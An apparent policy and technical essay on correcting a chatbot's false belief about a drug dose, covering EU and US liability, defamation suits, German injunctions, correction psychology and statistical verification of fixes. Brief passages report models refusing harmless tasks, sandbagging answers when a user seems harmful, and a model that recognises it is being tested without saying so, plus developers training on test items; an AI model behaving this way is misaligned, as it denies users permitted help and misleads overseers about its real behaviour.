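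Developers of the largest models already have a duty to report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer should report within ten days of learning that its model was, or may have been, involved in a death. But the developer would first have to hear of the death, and a doctor treating an overdose may never learn that the patient had consulted a chatbot.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It is meant for developers that neglect their duties under the Act and for risks on the scale of the whole EU. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), noted in a case described below that the Act gives injured people only the right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to whatever other laws provide.

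The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update the software needed to stay safe. Because the invented model is already on the market, the old rules would apply to it unless a later update changed it substantially.

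A court might not treat a wrong dose as a product defect. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

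A developer could argue that its model's answer is also just information. An injured patient could reply that faulty software produced the answer, whereas the newspaper printed a columnist's mistake. The patient's case looks stronger if the error came from the dosing calculator, because then software accepted a dangerous dose. No court appears to have decided this question for a language model.

US state laws on frontier AI were written for dangers other than false beliefs. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. In California, such incidents include injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving,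 for example, weapons of mass destruction or an AI that escapes control. A model's false belief about a drug dose would not qualify, however many patients took the wrong dose.

### Defamation in the United States

Defamation law has produced most of the court decisions about false answers, and they increasingly depend on what the company did after someone complained.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of such disputes from 報新聞, the court found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact, and that Walters had proved neither negligence nor any loss. He also had no evidence that anyone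 at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. The ruling therefore gives little reassurance to a developer that has already been warned about a false claim.

The activist Robby Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was giving false information about him. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote to him two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His letters of July 31 and August 12, 2025, reached Google's legal department. His lawsuit concerns 22 answers from August 14 to October 17, which included invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. A Google spokesperson responds in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* that the claims mostly concern hallucinations in Bard that the company "addressed in 2023".

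A public figure such as Starbuck must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. On July 24, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. Google pointed to its disclaimers, but the judge postponed deciding their effect because the court did not yet know what users had seen. The ruling accepts Starbuck's account only to decide whether the case can continue, so Google may still win.

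If a developer's lawyers receive a letter about the error, the developer may later be treated as having known about it. The lawyers need a quick way to pass the complaint to engineers, who can rerun the question and record the result.

Correcting only the reported sentences might not have been enough. Four of the 22 answers falsely placed Starbuck at the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol. Meta AI had made the same claim, according to 報新聞, so the claim may be a stable false belief with a common source. Many of the other answers look newly invented on a similar theme, as Gemma's story about Senator Blackburn may have been.

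Starbuck also alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's chatbot. Adams accepted it as possible at this early stage. But a chatbot normally has no access to such records, so the figure is probably another invention. Google's logs would be far better evidence. A developer that receives a complaint should preserve the relevant logs rather than delete them on schedule.

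Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended in August 2025 with an undisclosed settlement that made him an adviser to the company on political bias and hallucinations. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. By November 15, 報新聞 had found no ruling on the substance, and none of the five disputes it follows had ended in a court award. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, had dropped his plan to sue mainly because of the cost.

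A settlement with Meta sets no precedent, and courts have so far decided only where Wolf River's case will be heard. But Wolf River's claim shows how expensive an uncorrected error about a business could become, since customers may cancel contracts long before a court rules.

### Germany's orders to stop

German courts have acted faster, partly because the claimants asked for an order to stop rather than compensation. Such an order does not require proof that the company was at fault.

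In the Munich case, Google's AI Overviews linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other firms. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2, 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They submitted the form, but a search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

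On May 28 the court ruled largely for the publishers. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, because the text combined and judged its sources in new words and made connections that none of them contained. Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that people can read the overview as a complete answer, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court did not need to decide whether a duty to examine the text might arise only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had not compared its overview with the sources.

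Google also argued that the disputed text no longer appeared. The court rejected this argument because it could not rule out that the system would generate the text again. Under German law, a company can usually remove this risk of repetition by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement, but Google had not signed one. According to the summary of the ruling in SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), switching off the specific answer is not enough. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

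A business that had responded more helpfully ran into the same problem. Its chatbot had wrongly used the title "Facharzt", or medical specialist. According to a court text published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the business changed the chatbot and admitted the error in an April 2025 letter. It did not sign the undertaking, and the association sued. This appears to be the case in which a higher regional court in Hamm ruled on May 12, 2026, that a business is responsible for its chatbot's claims. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Oxford Law Blogs.

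Google did even less in a case from Aachen. On August 28, 2026, a doctor learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed, and the regional court then issued an injunction, according to Pfitzer (2026) in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*.

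On June 1 a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's complaint that AI Overviews used its trademarks to point users to cheaper imitations. Each statement in those overviews matched a linked search result, whereas the Munich overview contained claims that were not in its linked results. A false belief in a model's weights is more like the Munich case, because no source supports it.

A developer takes a risk by signing an undertaking not to repeat a claim if its remedy is imperfect. If 10,000 people a month ask about the claim and the corrected model still repeats it 0.1% of the time, it will do so about ten times a month, and each time could bring a penalty. The developer may therefore prefer to block all answers about the claimant.

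### How well corrections work on people

Suppose the notice reaches a patient who has been taking 40 milligrams for two months. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people respond to such corrections. They find that most people accept a correction but may keep reasoning from the false claim. Researchers call this the continued influence effect.

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. People first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke or the explosions. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. This may be because people prefer a complete but false account to one with a gap.

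Several meta-analyses have measured how much corrections help. *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.35, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship. Corrections worked fairly well on health claims (0.27) and less well on political ones (0.15). They worked much better on claims invented for an experiment (0.48) than on misinformation already in circulation (0.14). The false dose was already in circulation, but few patients are as attached to a number as people are to a political view.

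These figures compare people who received a correction with people who did not. Two other meta-analyses ask how much of the falsehood remains, by comparing corrected people with people who never saw it. They disagree considerably. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a large remaining effect, with d between 0.75 and 1.06. Here d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, found only r = −0.05 across 32 studies. Converting this with

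d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

gives a difference of about 0.1, roughly a tenth of the other estimate. The choice of studies presumably explains much of the gap. Both analyses agree that some influence remains on average, but the size is uncertain.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had seen it repeatedly, and when time had passed before the correction. All three could apply to a patient who trusts the chatbot, asked it twice and hears from the developer months later. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, which is a reason to deliver the notice in the same chat window instead of relying on a press release.

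Chan and colleagues found that a falsehood persisted more strongly in people who had thought of reasons to support it. A patient who felt better on 40 milligrams may have thought of such reasons. A detailed correction was associated with a stronger corrective effect than a bare denial but, puzzlingly, also with more persistence of the falsehood.

In *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* (2017), Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky found that a correction worked better when it explicitly repeated the false claim. A patient who reads only "the limit is 20 milligrams" may not realise that an earlier answer was wrong, so a notice might read: "The maximum daily dose is 20 milligrams, not the 40 our assistant gave you on June 3. The assistant confused two similar medicines. If you have been taking more than 20, call your pharmacist today." The developer should include the second sentence, which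 explains the error, only if it has established the cause.

A chatbot could also answer the patient's objections. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A false belief about a dose should be easier to correct than a conspiracy theory, provided the patient talks to a model that no longer gives the dose as 40.

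Most of this research measures what people say they believe or infer, often within the hour, so it is weaker evidence about whether patients change what they take. It also doesn't help with people the notice never reaches. Recalls of consumer goods corrected only about 6% of the items already in people's homes, which suggests there could be many such people.

### Notice or a silent fix

A developer could instead correct the model and say nothing. The best argument for this is that a warning can do more harm than the error. In October 1995, British authorities warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007), in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, explain that the risk had risen from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed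 in England and Wales the next year. A notice about the false dose could similarly frighten patients into stopping a medicine they need. Including the correct dose and whom to call would reduce that danger.

A second worry is that the notice would teach the falsehood to people who had never seen it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested this in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* In three experiments with a one-week delay, people who first saw a false claim in a correction did not generally rely on it more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. So repeating the wrong figure seems reasonably safe for human readers.

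People could also start to ignore notices if they receive too many. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of electronic prescribing warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. If a chatbot sent a notice for every wrong date or misspelled name, its users would soon learn to dismiss its notices, including one about a dangerous dose.

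Developers also have a legal reason to stay quiet, since issuing a notice means admitting the error and alerting potential claimants. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, although the recall alone doesn't create a presumption of defect. But silence gives limited protection once someone has complained. The Munich and Hamm courts ruled against companies whose systems had already stopped giving the disputed answers, and Starbuck is relying on Google's knowledge of his complaints.

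The strongest argument against a silent fix is that it does nothing for people who have already acted on the false belief. Suppose the invented model has given the false dose for six months. At 9,700 wrong answers a month, 58,200 people have read it, and if one in twenty took that dose, 2,910 are affected. If 60% of all the people who read the false dose also read a notice correcting it, and 70% of the affected people among them change their dose, the notice helps about 1,220 patients, or one for every 29 people who read it. These percentages are guesses, but even if the notice worked a tenth as well, it would protect more than 120 people with little effort.

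Hospitals face a similar choice when they discover, for example, that badly cleaned equipment has exposed thousands of patients to a very small risk of infection. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Dudzinski et al., 2010) recommends telling the patients unless there is a strong ethical case against it. A developer has far more errors to handle than a hospital, so it needs a higher threshold for contacting individuals.

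That threshold should depend on whether people could still prevent harm by acting on the notice. For a harmless error, a line in the public release notes is enough. If the model invented an accusation against someone, the developer should answer that person and correct the copies it controls. It should contact readers only if it can identify them without exposing their other conversations. The false dose justifies a direct notice to users and business customers on the day the developer confirms the error.

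## How can anyone verify that the remedy worked?

Once the developer has corrected the model and sent its notices, it has to decide whether the recall is over. Asking for the maximum daily dose and getting the answer 20 proves very little. The developer needs evidence for four separate claims:

1. The false answer is gone. The model no longer gives 40 milligrams as the limit, whatever the wording or language.
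2. The model uses the true answer in related tasks. The dosing calculator rejects an entry of 30.
3. Nothing else broke. Other medicines keep their own limits, and the model still answers questions about this one.
4. The fix lasts. The next version of the model, or the next change to its system prompt, does not bring back the 40.

A remedy can succeed on some of these and fail on others. A filter that blocks every answer naming the medicine removes the false dose, but patients can no longer learn the right one. A rollback may restore correct answers and a correct calculator, but the next update may undo the fix.

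Each claim also has to hold wherever the model runs. Suppose the model gets 200,000 questions a week for which the medicine's limit matters. (This is more than in the earlier examples because it includes API traffic and tasks such as the calculator.) The developer's app handles 120,000 of them, and a patch there has cut the error rate to 0.01%. The other 80,000 come through API customers who have not added the patch. The app gives about 12 wrong answers a week and the API customers' products give about 77,600, so the overall error rate is still 39%.

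The rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, using three definitions of failure from strict to broad. For the dose, the strict definition could cover only answers that state 40 as the limit. A broader one would add answers that don't comment on a user's figure of 40, and the broadest would add refusals. The developer should choose a definition before it sees the results.

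### How many tests are enough

If the developer runs 300 independent tests and finds no errors, the residual error rate could still be as high as about 1%. The reason is simple arithmetic. When the true rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

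If the corrected model passes all 300 tests, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, which is three divided by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with an error rate of 1% would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty.

| Independent tests, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong answers per week, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
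| 30 | 10% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

If one reader in twenty takes the dose, as guessed earlier, 2,000 wrong answers a week could put 100 more patients on a double dose each week, and 20 wrong answers could put one more on it. So 300 tests are clearly too few for a drug that can kill at 40 milligrams, though they are plenty for an error about the year of a battle.

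The usual formula for a margin of error fails when every answer is correct. It uses √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, so a perfect score gives a margin of zero, as if the developer knew the rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The temperature used in testing also matters. Lowering it makes answers more uniform, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that it also changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. Suppose that at the normal temperature, the corrected model gives the correct dose, 20, 97% of the time and the wrong dose, 40, 3% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it would always give the more likely answer and pass every test, yet it would still give the wrong dose to 3% of users at the normal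 setting.

### Ten samples of thirty phrasings

If a developer writes 30 phrasings of the question and samples ten answers to each, the 300 answers are not independent tests, because answers to the same phrasing tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose that after the correction, 5% of phrasings still produce the false dose every time and the rest never do. The probability that 30 randomly chosen phrasings include none of the bad ones is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Sampling each of the 30 ten times would leave that probability unchanged, while testing 300 different phrasings would reduce it to about one in five million.

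*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a formula from survey research for this problem, the design effect. It gives

effective number of tests = total answers ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1)),

where m is the number of samples per phrasing and ρ measures how strongly those samples agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 answers are worth about 55 independent tests, and the rule of three gives a highest plausible error rate of roughly 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and the rate could be 10%.

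When every answer is right, the developer can't estimate ρ from the results, but could estimate it from another test or assume the worst case for it. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests how models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, takes the second, more cautious approach. It rephrases each item five times but averages all the prompts about each symptom into a single result, leaving 42 results.

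Translations of the same question overlap too. Miller examined a mathematics test of 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 problems into several languages. Allowing for the overlap made the standard error 1.88 times larger, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. A Spanish version of the dose question is worth including, but it adds less information than an independent question would.

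The developer should therefore use its budget for new phrasings and tasks before repeated samples. For short answers, it can often avoid repeated sampling altogether. When the model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends reading the probability of each answer directly from the model. If the model gives "40" a probability of 0.2% after a question, the developer knows the rate for that question without sampling. This does not work when the model writes a dosing calculator, since many different programs could contain the error.

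### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a single try can overstate a model's ability. The benchmark tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and only details such as names or layout change within a group. Each model answered each question six times.

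On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86%. If a model misses one question once in six tries and gets everything else in the group right, it scores only 33% for that group, because four tries drawn from those six are all correct a third of the time. Small differences on a single try therefore become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

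The results also show that asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again revealed almost nothing, because it got nearly all its failed questions wrong every time. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered a question correctly four times in a row about 91% of the time, but the actual figure was 97.5%. Across the 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six tries and half from answers that varied.

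Changing the question revealed more. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group (correlation 0.09 to 0.20), and most groups with any failures had them on only one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. A developer that tried only a few phrasings of the dose question could easily miss the one that still produces the answer 40.

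These percentages do not predict how a model would answer questions about a corrected fact, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. But answers about the dose need the same kind of scoring, because a hospital that asks about the medicine hundreds of times a month needs the right answer every time.

Grading mistakes matter more when errors are rare. A second model reviewed the answers that the benchmark's automatic grader had marked wrong, and found that 3% of them, about 0.3% of all answers, might have been right. That rate hardly affects a benchmark, but in 30,000 tests of the dose it would produce about 90 false alarms, compared with three real errors if the true rate were 0.01%. Staff can read all 93 flagged answers. Wrong answers that the grader passes are more dangerous, and the developer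 can find them only by checking a sample of the passes. The developer should also grade complete answers, because the early editing tests greatly overstated success by supplying part of the answer.

### Finding rare errors with fewer tests

Running 30,000 varied tests is affordable for a short question but expensive for whole programs. Two recent methods reduce the number.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, made about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. The errors clustered heavily. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues first sampled versions evenly, then repeatedly shifted the sampling towards the values that caused errors. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weighted each error by how common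 that version really is, divided by how often they sampled it. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than even sampling for the same precision.

In the dose example, suppose programmers' requests make up 2% of the relevant questions but half of 1,000 tests. If those tests produce ten errors and the others none, each error has a weight of 2% ÷ 50% = 0.04, and the estimated error rate is 10 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04%, or 80 wrong answers a week. The sampling shifts only after the first errors appear, so the developer should begin with the kinds of question that exposed the false dose before the correction. The method can't find errors in kinds of question that nobody thought to include.

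The other method works when the developer has changed the weights. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B to avoid an insecure way of comparing passwords in code. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically made the mistake in 2,000 tries, so the tests could not show whether the training had helped.

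ALE reverses the training's effect on the model's probabilities and, if necessary, keeps going in the same direction past the original model, until the error is common enough to count. It then works back to estimate the fine-tuned model's error rate. For a choice between two one-word answers, the calculation is

log-odds = old log-odds + α × (old log-odds − new log-odds),

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of the false answer divided by that of the true one. An α of 0 gives the old model, −1 gives the corrected one, and values above 0 go beyond the old model. In the password test, where the original model's mistakes were also rare, an α of 4.5 produced 124 mistakes in 1,024 tries. The false dose would not need such a large shift, because the old model already gives it often. If the old model answered 40 with a probability of 97% and the corrected one does so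 with a probability of 0.01%, the log-odds are 3.48 and −9.21. Halfway between, at α = −0.5, they are −2.87, which is a probability of 5.4%. A few hundred samples would measure that well.

In this simple case, the developer could read the probabilities directly. ALE is useful for longer outputs such as code, where it uses the probability of every token in the failed answers to estimate how quickly the error rate falls. With about 1,000 graded answers, it could estimate error rates down to roughly one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. Reichherzer and colleagues did not test ALE on a factual correction. It also requires token probabilities from both versions of the model, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. ALE estimates the error rate only for the prompts it is given, so the prompts still need to cover a wide range of phrasings.

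### Corrections that go too far

A model can learn to reject the false claim so strongly that it also rejects related true ones. It might deny that another medicine's limit is 40 milligrams, or refuse to discuss doses at all. Several experiments described earlier showed similar damage. In one, a model that had learned to include 7 in "at most 7" began to miscount lists without a 7.

The test set therefore needs questions whose correct answers did not change. Some should have 40 as the correct answer. Others should concern related medicines, or doses of this medicine on which the old and new limits agree, such as 15 and 50. The developer should count refusals of ordinary questions as errors, as Kelly and colleagues did. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on their harmless tasks, which lowered its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points.

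Comparing the two versions question by question makes small damage easier to detect. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 neighbouring questions right and the corrected one gets 940. The difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance if we look only at the total scores. But if ten answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, the correction almost certainly did some harm. If 60 changed from right to wrong and 50 changed the other way, chance is still a good explanation. Miller recommends such paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions.

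### After the next update

A passing result applies only to the version the developer tested. New weights, a new system prompt, a different search index or a changed filter could bring back the false dose. If each monthly update had a 5% chance of undoing the correction, the chance of at least one relapse in a year would be 46%.

Routine checks can be fairly small. By the rule of three, about 150 independent questions give a 95% chance of catching an error that has returned at a rate of 2%. If the old belief has returned in full, the first few questions will reveal it. The developer should run such a check before every release and repeat the large test after any change to the training. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows one factual correction through successive releases of a commercial model, so it is unclear how often corrected errors return.

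### A test for each remedy

The remedies have different weaknesses, so a test that suits one can miss the most likely failure of another. In the table, "reach" means the share of affected users, products or copies that received the remedy.

| Remedy | Test most likely to expose failure | Evidence of reach | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt patch | Long conversations in which the user objects or asks for an answer from the model's own knowledge | A list of apps and business customers whose prompts contain the correction | Any user can test an app; each customer can check its own prompt |
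| Retrieval | Requests that do not name the medicine or do not start a search | The share of relevant conversations in which the software fetched the official label | The operator, from its logs; users, if the app shows its sources |
| Output filter | "Two 20-milligram tablets", code with a limit of 40, and true statements that mention 40 | A list of products whose answers pass through the filter | Anyone with access to the product |
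| Knowledge editing | Negated questions, consequences of the fact, and an old document that gives the previous dose | The share of traffic that goes to the edited version | The developer; anyone, for an open-weight model |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | The dosing calculator and other practical tasks | The share of traffic that goes to the new version | The developer; API customers, if the version has its own name |
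| SDF | Unrelated questions, to see whether the model keeps mentioning the medicine or treats invented things as real | The share of traffic that goes to the new version | The developer; API customers, if the version has its own name |
| Rollback | The full test set on the restored version, including errors that later updates had fixed | The share of traffic that goes to the restored version | The developer; outsiders who saved answers from that version |
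| Withdrawal | Requests to every snapshot, cloud service and fine-tuned copy | Confirmation from each service that requests now fail; no count exists for downloaded copies | Customers and cloud companies |
| User notice | Asking recipients what the limit is and what dose they now take | Notices delivered, answered and unanswered, counted separately | An independent survey firm or a regulator |

A developer can check whether a notice worked by following the effectiveness checks that the FDA expects in recalls. Suppose it asks 1,000 recipients for the correct limit, 300 reply, and 270 of those know it. That is 90% of those who replied, but only 27% of those asked. The 700 who didn't reply may also have ignored the notice.

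### Watching live conversations

A random sample of real conversations covers what people ask, including tasks that the writers of test questions didn't think of. Conversations from different users are also closer to independent tests than repeated samples of one phrasing, unless much of the traffic comes from one source, such as a hospital's software. If staff check 3,000 relevant conversations drawn at random and find no errors, the error rate in such conversations is probably below 0.1%.

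The developer needs software to screen conversations for wrong answers on a larger scale. Anthropic already does this for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses for the model to assess the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

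If a similar check for the false dose worked equally well, and 0.1% of the 200,000 weekly answers were still wrong, the check would flag about 156 of the 200 wrong answers and nearly 2,000 correct ones. Only 7% of the flagged answers would be real errors, so a second check would have to sort them. A model that still believes the limit is 40 would also assess its own answers poorly, so the instruction should give the correct limit, or a different model should assess the answers.

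Live monitoring is incomplete because the developer often can't read API customers' conversations, and its search for relevant ones may miss a dose calculator whose author never named the medicine. The developer might measure the error rate in its own app precisely but know almost nothing about hospital software, where a wrong dose could do the most damage. Those hospitals would have to run the same check and report the totals.

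### Tests that the developer cannot see

A developer that wrote the test questions could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model would then pass the test and still give the false dose when a question was worded differently. A pharmacists' association, a university or a regulator could prevent this by writing its own questions and reporting only how many answers were wrong in each category.

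Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept the other 432 private. They work at Google, whose models are among those tested, and a Google model does the grading. The best scores went to OpenAI models, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But when a test is used to verify a remedy, the people who hold the questions should have no stake in the result.

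Test questions may not stay secret once they have been used. Outsiders have to send them to a model running on the developer's servers, and the developer could find them in its logs. Testers therefore need new questions for each round, and should send them from ordinary accounts so that they look like normal use. They should also test any older versions of the model still in service.

Outside checks are more convincing if the developer announces its target before the test, much as the Tesla inquiry asked what effect the company had predicted. The developer might promise an error rate below 0.01% for direct questions and below 0.1% for dosing software, and outsiders could then judge the result against those figures. They would still depend on the developer to learn how far the fix has reached, including how many customers still use an old snapshot of the model.

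### Readings from inside the model

A model might give the right dose in every test and still represent 40 milligrams as the true limit, as some of the earlier experiments on belief depth suggest. Researchers can use probes and similar tools to check for this in the model's internal activity.

Examining a model's internals can show that a wrong answer does not come from a false belief. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, it got only 48.1% right. Reducing one internal feature related to refusal brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model could evidently still find the right answers. A corrected model might likewise give a wrong dose to someone who seems to be planning an overdose, and more training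 on the correct dose limit would not fix that.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another tool, which translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model is trained to describe a piece of the activity in words, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for a recall because a model that recognises a test might answer more carefully than it does for a patient. But the training rewards descriptions for how well the second copy can rebuild the activity from them, not directly for accuracy, so a description can sound plausible and be wrong.

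As of December 3, Anthropic used interpretability tools as the basis for monitors of its released models but did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that the company wants these tools because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is similarly cautious, describing many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers do not yet understand well.

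Outsiders can rarely take these readings because doing so requires the model's weights. For the developer, the readings are most useful as a warning. If a probe still rates 40 milligrams as true after the model has answered 20 in every test, the developer should try longer conversations and more practical tasks before ending the recall. Those tests are still needed when the probe rates 20 as true.
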